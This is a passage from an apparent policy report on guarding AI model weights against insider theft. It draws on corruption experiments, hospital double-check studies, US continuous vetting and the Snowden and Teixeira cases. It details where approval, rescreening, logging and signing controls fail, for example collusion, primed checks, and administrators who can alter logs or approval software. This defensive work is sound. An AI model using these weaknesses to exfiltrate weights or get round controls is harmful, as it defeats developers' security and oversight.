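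Such repairs help against employees who have no permission to copy weights but look for a way round the controls. They do little against employees who already have permission. In the earlier example, 180 people in the first group accounted for 0.009 expected thefts a year, assuming one attempt in ten succeeds. If repairs cut the success rate to one in fifty, the figure would fall to 0.0018.

Anthropic says that within months of the first version of its framework in 2023, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar one. Neither Google DeepMind's stated principle of least privilege nor Google's account of its production controls shows who can access the weights.

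Anthropic notes that governments have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as through laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Outsiders can use a published framework to hold a developer to what it wrote, as Habryka tried to do, but they still need evidence that the controls work.

### Who has checked

Anthropic reports several outside checks. It holds four security and AI-management certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, which requires an auditor to test whether a company's controls operate as described over several months. Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Hired attackers look for weaknesses that could expose the model weights. The public knows about these checks from Anthropic, whose 2025 report doesn't include the auditors'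 findings.

| Developer's statement | Date | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to weights needs a second person's authorization | May 2025 | Audits and certifications, as Anthropic reports them |
| Anthropic: egress limits are in place, in preliminary form | May 2025 | No published rate to check |
| Clinton, replying to Habryka: ASL-3 covers cloud hosts | 2025 | NCC Group's review of Amazon's server design |
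| Anthropic: prototypes of isolated environments exist | October 2026 | None cited; the company assesses its own progress |
| OpenAI, in The Indian Express: the main repository holds no weights | November 2026 | Hacktron's break-in, which fits the claim but doesn't test it |

The current policy adds an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and safeguards. It must get an outside review of any report that covers a model that can automate AI research if it has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. The policy doesn't require them to know about security, although Anthropic may assign parts of a report to different experts.

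### What outsiders cannot tell

None of these statements gives the number of people who can get access to weights, which is the first input to the probability model. The estimates in the LessWrong dispute show how much this number matters. If each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, 50 people would make one attempt every 40 years on average, while 3,000 would make three every two years.

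Outsiders also can't tell how often approvers refuse requests. A refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a rate of 1 percent could mean that staff are honest or that approvers accept almost everything without looking. A developer that tests its approvers with fake bad requests could publish the share they catch, which would be much more informative.

Anthropic says that permissions expire automatically, but it doesn't say after how long. It also doesn't say how quickly it withdraws them when someone resigns or comes under suspicion. In the earlier example, copying two terabytes with no egress limit took 27 minutes, so a company that takes an hour to revoke access would be too late to stop the theft. If egress were limited to 1 megabyte a second, the thief could copy less than 0.2 percent of the weights in that hour.

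Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That is a good reason to keep secret the names of people with access, and perhaps the exact egress limit. A thief would gain much less from learning that 40 people have access, or that the company can revoke it in ten minutes. If a developer considers even those figures too sensitive, it could let an outside auditor check them and publish a range.

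## Experiments on second approvers and double checks

A developer that requires a second person to approve every copy of its weights can still lose them if the approver joins in the theft or fails to notice it. No known experiment on access to weights has tested the earlier example's assumption that approvers pass 20 percent of bad requests. The nearest evidence on approvers joining in comes from laboratory games about bribery and lying. For approvers failing to notice, it comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a drug before the patient gets it.

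### Two officials and a bribe

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the two-person rule on 192 participants at the University of Munich. One participant played a briber, who could send up to 12 units of money to an official. The experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and grant a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

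In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. Each chose alone at first. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

Lone officials completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 percent when each member received as much as a lone official would have, and 42 percent when they had to share the bribe. If each member of a pair had been as corruptible as a lone official and had decided independently, both would have agreed to a deal about 6 percent of the time.

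Much of the difference arose after the first vote. On 144 occasions one official first voted for the favour and the other against it, and 86 of these ended in a corrupt deal, although the objector could have stopped it by not changing their vote. If the first votes had been final, and the officials had still voted as they did, pairs would have completed 24 and 22 percent of deals, about as many as lone officials. Schikora also sorted the officials' messages by content and found that more than half of the statements argued for a strategy that would keep the bribes coming, while 12 percent mentioned the harm to other people.

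*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany. As in Munich, it found more corruption when groups decided than when individuals did, among both those who paid bribes and those who took them.

These games are a poor guide to how often an approver would help steal weights. Every official knew that a bribe might come in each round and that the other official would profit too, and neither could report the other. A thief at an AI developer has to raise the subject with a colleague who may report it to the security team. But the games show that a veto is weak protection once both people stand to gain and can talk it over. The earlier example assumed that a thief recruits the approver in 5 percent of attempts. If the true figure were 50 percent, collusion alone would allow 0.005 thefts a year, more than double the 0.002 that got past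 the approver in that example.

### Pairs who profit from each other's lies

Colleagues can also cheat an employer together without being bribed. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. The first person rolled and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported another. If the two reports matched, each person received that many euros; otherwise neither received anything. Each pair did this 20 times.

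Honest pairs would have reported matching dice rolls about 17 percent of the time. The 20 pairs in the main experiment reported a match 82 percent of the time, and in half of the pairs the second person claimed one in every round. People who rolled both dice themselves claimed a match 55 percent of the time, so having a partner made people lie more.

In another version, the second person earned one euro per round regardless of the outcome, while the first still profited only from a match. Matches fell to about 42 percent. The second person still lied fairly often to benefit a stranger, but much less than when they shared the profit. Weisel and Shalvi found similar results when they repeated both versions in Britain, where doubling the payments made no difference.

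An approver whose bonus depends on the same product launch as the engineer's is in a position like that of participants in the first version. A security engineer on a fixed salary is closer to those in the second. The comparison is loose because nobody could check the dice, whereas an approval system records who approved what.

Approvers can also gain goodwill by being lax. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat for money and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and this trust affected how much they invested in a later game. Leaders earned this goodwill only when the cheating was collaborative, not when it came at the leader's expense. Stealing weights harms the approver's own employer, so few approvers would be popular for knowingly allowing it. But an engineer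 who approves teammates' ordinary requests with little scrutiny may well become popular, and a thief on the team can exploit that habit.

The problem gets worse when people can pick their partners. In an experiment that allowed this, dishonest people looked for a partner who would also lie. Honest people didn't lie themselves, but they stayed with partners who did and profited from the lies. If a developer lets engineers choose their approver, some will probably choose the one who asks the fewest questions.

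It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a workplace. Participants in such games are often students, and Schikora's earned about €14 on average. An approver who helps to steal weights could lose a career or go to prison. In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants and found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and more when nobody else got hurt. Both findings suggest that approvers at an AI developer would behave better than the players did. However, they also found more dishonesty when more money was at stake, and a foreign intelligence service can pay far more than these games do. Knowing about the harm does not always stop people either. In two of Schikora's sessions, corrupt deals reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders, and this made no significant difference.

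### Two nurses and a dose

In the earlier example, most of the bad requests that get through do so because an honest approver misses something. There is more evidence about such mistakes from hospitals than from laboratory studies of corruption, although much of the hospital evidence is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) found 13 relevant studies and rated only three of them good. Two of those three measured whether a second check reduced errors.

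Douglass and colleagues ran a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a pretend patient. They planted two mistakes, a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Some pairs had to give a drug that needs a double check under hospital policy, and the others had to give one that doesn't. Every double-checking pair noticed the wrong drug, but only a third noticed the wrong dose. Because the two groups handled different drugs, the drug may explain part of the difference in their results. The sample was also so small that the true effect of double-checking on catching dose errors could be anything from zero to very large.

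In the other good study, Härkänen and colleagues observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were 56 percent lower when two nurses had checked the dose. But the study did not assign the checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

Koyama and colleagues gave a rating of only fair to a much larger trial, which Kruse and colleagues published in 1992. Wards for elderly patients in Australia switched between single and double checks over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses. Double checks reduced errors by a little under a third, but the researchers learned of some kinds of error only if staff reported them.

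None of these studies shows how carefully nurses check on an ordinary day. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. For 3,563 of those doses, the hospital required an *independent* check, in which the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. The nurses did this for 36 doses. For 3,296, they did a *primed* check, in which the first nurse gave away some of the answer, for instance by naming the drug. The other 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. A manager who counted both kinds of check would have seen 93 percent compliance, although only 1 percent of the doses got the independent check that the hospital required.

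For the remaining 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time.

| Evidence | Errors without a second check | Errors with one | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse and colleagues' trial | 2.98 per 1,000 doses | 2.12 per 1,000 | 71% |
| Douglass and colleagues' simulation, wrong dose | Missed by 91% | Missed by 67% | 74% |
| Douglass and colleagues' simulation, wrong drug | Missed by 46% | Missed by none | 0% |
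| Sydney hospital, check required | 71 per 100 doses | 72 per 100 | 101% |
| Sydney hospital, check optional | 37 per 100 doses | 29 per 100 | 78% |

The share of errors that remained corresponds roughly to q in the probability model, the share of bad requests that an approver passes. Except for wrong-drug errors, every figure is far above the assumed 20 percent. If approvers at the example company passed 74 percent of bad requests, expected thefts with 20 privileged roles would be 0.0074 a year instead of 0.002. The second approver would then stop 26 percent of attempts, slightly less than the 30 percent assumed for screening. The benefit of cutting the roles from 200 to 20 would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

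A developer should not assume that 74 percent applies to its own approvers. The nurses were looking for honest mistakes, whereas a thief would disguise a request, making it harder to catch. Errors were also common in Sydney, but only one request in 520,000 is a theft in the example, so approvers would have less reason to stay alert. But a request to copy weights to an unknown server could be as conspicuous as the wrong drug, which every double-checking pair caught, so the figure depends heavily on what a developer shows its approvers.

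### Why second checks become a formality

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks when they were interrupted or busy, when no second nurse was free, or when the risk seemed low. Training, reminders and bar-code systems got more nurses to follow the rules, but few studies had tested these measures well. Better adherence doesn't guarantee fewer errors, as the Sydney hospital's 93 percent figure shows.

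Koyama and colleagues also describe a problem with responsibility, citing interviews and similar research in which each checker relied on the other, or a junior nurse was reluctant to correct a senior one. The observers in the simulation saw examples of such deference. These findings support Google engineers' concern that people may not refuse a manager's request, and Sagan's argument that guards make less effort when others are also watching.

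Staff may also skip most of a check, even in an exercise about safety. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants typically performed only one of the seven steps in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, which was the step performed most often.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce, but defended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The Sydney results include only 36 independent checks, too few to measure their effect, so they don't refute this position. They suggest, however, that writing independent checks into hospital policy isn't enough to get staff to check independently.

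*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, is weak evidence against reserving double checks for the riskiest drugs, which is what using them judiciously usually means. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs during preparation, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that double-checked every drug and 9 of the 24 that double-checked none. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to cause more errors than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily their staff reported mistakes.

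### Designing an approval that is a real check

Developers can use software to prevent priming, which is hard to do in hospitals when two nurses stand at the same trolley. When an engineer asks to copy a checkpoint, the approver's screen could show the file, its size and its destination as recorded by the storage system, along with the rule for when such a copy is allowed. The approver would record a decision before reading the engineer's explanation. Similarly, code reviewers could read a change before reading its author's summary.

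A refusal should also be hard to reverse in private. In Schikora's game, most objectors gave way after they learned that their partner disagreed. If the engineer contests a refusal, the system could send the case to a third person who sees both sides in writing, instead of letting the engineer persuade the approver to change their mind.

The experiments also support using approvers from outside the engineer's team, whose pay doesn't depend on the engineer's project and who have less goodwill to lose by asking questions. The system should choose the approver, for the reason Clark and Wilson gave and because dishonest people look for willing partners. Rotating approvers may also help. Schikora's officials worked with the same partner and briber for ten rounds, and many argued for granting a favour now to be paid again later. Schikora didn't test rotation, so its effect is a guess from this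 result. Outside approvers may know too little to recognise a strange request, so they need better information.

According to Leib, dishonesty also spreads within groups. Leib suggests acting on small lapses early and forgiving people who report wrongdoing they took part in. Such an amnesty would let an approver who has already granted one improper favour come forward instead of remaining open to blackmail.

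Approvers need few enough requests to read each one properly. In Sydney, a check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, the 100 requests a week in the earlier example would take nearly 11 hours, or about half an hour for each of the 20 engineers. That is manageable, but ten times as many requests would take each engineer more than five hours a week, and people would start to skim. Making approval optional wouldn't solve this, because a thief would never ask for it. Optional checks did better than required ones in Sydney, but there nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to choose a second check, perhaps because they were unsure of themselves.

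Software can take over the routine comparisons. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals included in Koyama and colleagues' review, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when two nurses checked, compared with 4 of 12 when nurses scanned bar codes. These numbers are small and the reviewers rated the study poor, but a scanner at least compares the drug with the order the same way every time. An AI developer's system could likewise reject any copy to an unapproved destination and leave people to judge whether an unusual but permitted copy makes sense.

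If the security team also sent approvers one fake bad request a week, about one request in a hundred would be bad, which would give approvers a reason to keep looking. After a year the company would have 52 results. If approvers had passed a fifth of the fakes, the true rate at which they pass bad requests of that kind would probably be between about 10 and 30 percent. That range is wide, but it would come from the company's own approvers and systems rather than from nurses or students.

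## What rescreening and continuous vetting programmes find

A company can test its approvers with fake requests but has no similar way to test its rescreening. Most of the evidence on rescreening comes from the US government, which rechecks far more people than any company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

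### People who turn after they are cleared

The best argument for rescreening is that people change after a background check. An engineer who was honest at 28 may have gambling debts at 35, or a grievance over a lost promotion. Even with access controls, a few people can still copy weights or approve copies, and someone has to keep judging whether they deserve that trust.

John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with codes, had been betraying the Navy for 20 years when investigators caught him in 1985. A check every five years would have happened about four times in that period. His case is better evidence that trusted people can betray their employer than that repeated checks catch them.

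The scandal led the Defense Department to set up a personnel security research centre, which keeps a database of spying cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) used it to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. An earlier study in the series, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), covered 173.

Of the 209, 67 began in 1990 or later, and these were usually middle-aged men. Sixty percent of them volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 24 percent, and family or friends recruited 16 percent. This pattern fits people who changed during a career better than agents who took a job to spy. But Herbig could count only cases that became public, and a well-trained planted agent is probably less likely to get caught.

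Herbig also looked at personal crises that came before the offence. Some, such as a bankruptcy or an arrest, leave a record that a later check can find, but a quarrel with a manager usually doesn't.

Money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 28 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties were second in the recent group, at 22 percent. Sixty-eight percent of the recent group received no payment, so investigators would have found no unexplained deposits in their bank accounts. Financial checks might still have revealed debts before they began spying, but would miss many people who spied for a cause or out of resentment.

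A growing share of offenders also had no security clearance, so a programme that rechecks only cleared staff would not have covered them. An AI developer that rescreens only the 20 people who can copy weights would likewise leave out the other 180, some of whom may find a way round the controls.

### From a check every few years to a check every day

The Department of Defense says it used to reinvestigate people with a Secret clearance every ten years and those with a Top Secret clearance every five. Backlogs could stretch these intervals. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones cites a 2017 government guide that gives the Top Secret interval as six years.

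In October 2021 the department announced that it had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. It later phased out the old reinvestigations. Agencies scheduled 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms. At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering the reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Cleared contractors must still fill in an updated questionnaire every five years, under rules that DCSA (2026) announced in May.

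Under continuous vetting, software regularly searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records. DCSA (2022) planned to add checks on foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. Some criminal records come from the FBI's Rap Back service, which notifies an agency when the FBI receives new criminal-history information about someone the agency has enrolled. ClearanceJobs (2024), a recruitment site for cleared staff, reports 2,232 Rap Back alerts among more than 602,000 people in part of 2024. Of these, 1,258 were for arrests, and one concerned a dead person whose fingerprints had turned up at a crime scene.

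Suppose the police charge a cleared engineer with drunk driving. DCSA's director said the agency would learn of the charge the next day (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Staff first check whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather the facts, including anything in the engineer's favour. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether to suspend the clearance, revoke it or leave it in place.

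The director's main example in 2021 was an employee with an arrest warrant for attempted murder. DCSA received the alert a day after the incident, and the police then made an arrest, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. Federal Times (2021) reported that the employee's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Continuous vetting quickly alerted the employer to a suspect the police already knew about.

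The Defense Department estimates that problems now surface about three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*. If problems arise at random times, a check every six years finds them three years late on average, which roughly matches the Top Secret figure. A check every ten years should find them about five years late, so the seven-year figure implies that reinvestigations ran late or that problems tended to arise early in the cycle.

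Both figures apply only to problems that leave a record. DCSA can learn of an arrest years sooner, but it gets no alert when someone privately decides to sell secrets.

### How many alerts, and what follows

Continuous vetting finds many problems that employees don't report. In part of the 2021 fiscal year, DCSA received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 cleared contractors, around 6 percent of the total, ClearanceJobs reports. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money. Roughly half of these contractors hadn't reported the problem, although the rules required them to. A company that relies on staff to declare debts and arrests will probably miss many of them.

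Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025. Czyz is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Jones measured the bars on a government chart and estimated that alerts with new information peaked near 125,000 in summer 2025, then fell to about 50,000 by the end of the year. The government hasn't explained the fall.

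Jones also cites an official rate for late 2025 of 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, an AI developer with 200 people in privileged roles would get about nine alerts a year. In the earlier example, those 200 people make an average of one theft attempt every ten years, so the company would review about 90 alerts per attempt, even if every thief triggered one. With 20 people in privileged roles, it would get about one alert a year. A private company would probably get fewer alerts because it can search fewer records.

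Known spying is rarer still. Herbig's 67 recent offenders average 2.6 a year, while Jones's lower figure of 50,000 alerts a quarter comes to 200,000 a year. That is about 77,000 alerts for each known offender, though the periods differ and some spies go undiscovered. This ratio is not a fair measure of the programme, because much of DCSA's work is finding staff who have become violent, indebted or unreliable in other ways. These people may be a danger without ever stealing anything.

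Each alert takes staff time to review. During the spring quarter of 2026, the queue of alerts awaiting further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The growth also lengthened the queue for background checks on new staff. In September a security executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, ExecutiveGov reports. Contractors asked DCSA what kinds of alerts it was getting and how long they took to resolve.

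Auditors have found problems with both the software and the statistics. The Defense Department has been building a new vetting system since 2016 and originally expected to finish in 2019. By 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor". By mid-2026 the council had enrolled 78 percent of the vetted workforce, but only 54 percent of people in "public trust" jobs, which give no access to secrets but can still be abused. It had planned to enroll everyone in those jobs by September 2025.

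GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that officials use to oversee the clearance process, including some on continuous vetting. It found that 39 percent were inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were wrong by at least half. The sample covered only seven agencies, but these report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

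It is therefore hard to learn how many people lose access because of an alert. The council's regular measures include alerts, enrolments and processing times, but not suspensions or revocations. DCSA reports about 722,800 clearance decisions in fiscal 2025 without separating approvals from refusals. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) found that both departments it examined could count the clearances they had revoked, but not the people they had notified of a possible revocation.

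Even a complete count of revoked clearances wouldn't show how many thefts the checks prevented. Someone who loses a clearance over unpaid debts might never have sold a secret, and the checks may deter other people from trying. Researchers could get part of the answer by finding what share of convicted spies had an arrest, a debt or another visible problem before they first passed on information. That share would be the most that record checks could have caught in time, not counting anyone they deterred.

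### A stricter programme for nuclear weapons

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or control nuclear weapons. As well as using records, it requires supervisors and medical staff to report anything that might affect a person's judgement, such as heavy drinking or a new prescription. A commander can suspend the person from nuclear duties the same day. According to figures collected by Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, the military permanently removed roughly 3 to 5 percent of members each year from 1975 to 1990, for reasons that included drug abuse, negligence and mental illness.

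Continuous vetting produces about 4.5 actionable alerts a year per 100 people, and many of those people presumably keep their clearances. The nuclear programme removed people about as often as continuous vetting flags them. At the nuclear programme's rate, an AI developer with 20 privileged staff would lose three to five people every five years.

Most of the people the military removed were probably no threat to the weapons. The military accepts this because one failure could be catastrophic, and because the job lets it test people for drugs and consult their doctors. An AI developer could copy the quick suspension without the medical surveillance. Managers would have less reason to hesitate if suspension were routine and paid, and if honest people got their access back within days.

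### When supervisors see the warning

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, for sharing classified documents on the chat platform Discord. The Air Force inspector general found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified material. Supervisors told him the next month to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, but in January 2023 someone again caught him reading material unrelated to his job.

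None of Teixeira's colleagues gave security officials the full story. According to the inspector general, a few knew enough to see the pattern and deliberately withheld details, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. A full report would probably have ended the leak months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

The Defense Department had already enrolled its clearance holders in continuous vetting. But Teixeira's warning signs appeared in his office and on a classified network, and a search of court and bank records would not have found them. A stricter access system might have done more, because he could open intelligence that his work didn't require. His supervisors already knew about the warning signs, but they needed a way to report them that they trusted.

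NIST's catalogue of security controls cites compelling evidence that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as a long-running grievance or conflicts with colleagues. A company has this information in its own employment records, but no government database includes it.

### What a private employer can check

AI developers can't search terrorism databases or enroll their staff in Rap Back as a federal agency can. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to get as close to government vetting as a private company can. It sorts every job into one of five *sensitivity levels*, based on the job's access to protected models and critical systems, and requires companies to review each job's level every year.

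| Level | Background check | Extra obligations | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement | More often as the level rises |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | More often as the level rises |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval | More often as the level rises |
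| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Rules for custodians; limits on later employment | Every 13 months |

The disclosure form copies the one the US government uses for security clearances, but the company can verify the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. Between rescreenings, staff at the lower levels get periodic criminal-record checks and audits of their accounts. At the top level, the company closely monitors how custodians use the most restricted systems. The company can suspend a person's access if a warning sign appears.

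The five-month difference between the top and bottom intervals matters less than it may seem. A scheduled check catches a thief only if it falls between the first visible sign and the theft. If a record, such as a court judgment for debt, appears three months before the theft, the chance that a check falls within those three months is three divided by the number of months between checks. The last column uses an illustrative figure of 40 percent for the share of thieves who leave such a record.

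| Interval between checks | Chance that a check falls in time | Share of all thieves caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5 years | 5% | 2% |
| 18 months (SL5 draft, lowest level) | 17% | 7% |
| 13 months (SL5 draft, highest level) | 23% | 9% |
| 6 months (RAND's SL3) | 50% | 20% |
| Daily | Almost 100% | 40% |

The earlier probability model assumed that screening catches 30 percent of thieves. With these numbers, only daily checks would catch that many. If the record appeared a year before the theft, checks every 18 months would catch 27 percent and checks every 13 months would catch 37 percent, so the share caught depends heavily on how long thieves take to act after the record appears. In either case, no schedule can catch more than the 40 percent who leave a record.

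The table also assumes that the company acts on an alert at once. If it took four months to resolve an alert, a thief who acted after three would succeed however often the company checked. Suspending access during the review avoids this, and it is easier where access is already temporary, because the company can refuse the next request. A developer that first had to find old permissions might take days to suspend access.

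Thiergart and colleagues propose three ways the government could make up for the limits of private vetting. A developer could take on classified contracts, which would bring some of its staff into the clearance system. Agencies could share information with developers. Or Congress could pass a law that gives developers new powers to vet their staff.

*AI Security Priorities* argues for government help because the few private companies developing the most advanced AI face foreign states with resources that no company can match alone. It therefore calls for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, and for governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers. But it does not place vetting among its ten most important priorities.

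Shared intelligence would help most against planted agents. A company sees an applicant with a clean record and good references, while a counterintelligence agency might know that one of the referees works for a foreign intelligence service. The government also has experience vetting private employees, since its system already covers more than 13,000 companies and other outside organisations.

The US clearance system is slow. Jones reports that an initial Top Secret clearance took 205 days on average in late 2025, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Clearances also generally go only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. A vetting scheme for AI work would need different rules, or developers would have to keep some of their best researchers away from the model weights.

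Government checks also failed to stop many of the spies in Herbig's study, even though the agencies could search records that no AI developer can. Three-quarters of the recent offenders passed on information before anyone stopped them. A developer whose staff had passed government checks would be better protected against planted agents, but it would still need a second approver to guard against employees whose loyalty changes after their last check.

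## Administrators who build and run the controls

Requiring a second approver protects model weights only if the software blocks each request until that person approves it. A company can place controls on the people who write and run that software, but then it needs people to run those controls. However many layers it adds, it still has to trust some people, mostly system administrators.

### Jobs that can undo a control

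Five jobs at an AI developer are especially sensitive because anyone in them could weaken the protections around the weights without asking for a copy.

| Job | What one person could do alone | What narrows it | Whom the company still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the approval software | Change the rule that a copy needs two people | Review by a colleague; reproducible builds | Reviewers, and the makers of the programming tools |
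| Holding the key that signs approved code | Make servers accept code that nobody reviewed | Splitting the key among several people | Any group with enough shares |
| Managing identities | Add an account to a privileged role | A second approver for role changes; regular comparison with staff records | Whoever keeps the staff records |
| Running the logs | Delete evidence | A copy held by a separate team | That team |
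| Repairing systems in an emergency | Skip the approval | An alarm that goes to another team | Whoever answers the alarm |

Code reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but servers run a compiled version that people can't easily read. Whoever controls the machine that compiles the code could swap in a different program after the review. A *reproducible build*, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file, helps to detect such a swap. Two teams can compile the code on separate machines and compare the results before anyone installs the program. This takes some preparation, because compiling tools often add details, such as the date, that make the files differ.

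Signing keys matter most in a design like the SL5 draft, where Weight Enclaves run only signed code, because whoever holds the key decides in practice which programs can read the weights. Splitting the key prevents anyone from signing alone, but busy keyholders may still sign whatever a colleague sends them. Each signer could first check that the file matches the one from the reproducible build.

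Logs need a similar separation. The company can send each entry immediately to storage that a different team runs, where administrators can add entries but can't change or delete them. It can also include in each entry a short fingerprint of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so the separate team needs to keep only the latest one to detect tampering. Neither measure helps with actions that the system never recorded.

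An emergency-access alarm is useless if the engineer who triggers it is also the person on duty to answer it. The alarm should reach people outside the repair team by a route that still works during an outage, and those people need the power to cut the connection at once. Alarms should also be rare, because if engineers use emergency access every week for honest repairs, the people on duty may stop looking into them.

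### Why reading the code isn't enough

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument that some trust is unavoidable. He described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this change. But an earlier compiler compiles each new one, so Thompson made the altered version pass the change on to its successors. The secret way in would then remain even if the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean.

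Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a company from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. A reproducible build won't expose an altered compiler if both teams use it, because their files will be identical and contain the same flaw.

An AI developer can't vet everyone who worked on its compilers, operating systems and chips, since most of them work for other companies, so it also needs to check the systems themselves. A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that describes a way to detect a compromised compiler. The developer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces. To escape notice, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers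 in matching ways. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hardware by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on every network link between sites.

Thompson's argument therefore rules out certainty, but a developer can still increase the number of unconnected people who would all have to be dishonest for tampering to succeed. It should also keep this danger in proportion, because tampering with a compiler takes rare skill, while an administrator with standing access to the storage system already has all the permissions a thief needs.

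### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Defense Department's inspector general estimates that an NSA contractor there took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Newspapers began publishing stories based on Snowden's documents in June 2013.

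Snowden was a system administrator with a Top Secret clearance. An analyst needs access to particular databases, while an administrator maintains the machines and networks that many analysts use. NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had this level of authority in certain parts of the agency (The Washington Times, 2013).

The agency already had strict rules for analysts who searched its database of Americans' phone records. At the same hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, Alexander's deputy, Chris Inglis, said that only 22 people could approve a phone number for a search. They needed a written reason, and the Justice Department reviewed the searches. An AI developer could have a similar imbalance, with 20 researchers who need approval for each copy of the weights and many more administrators who maintain the storage underneath.

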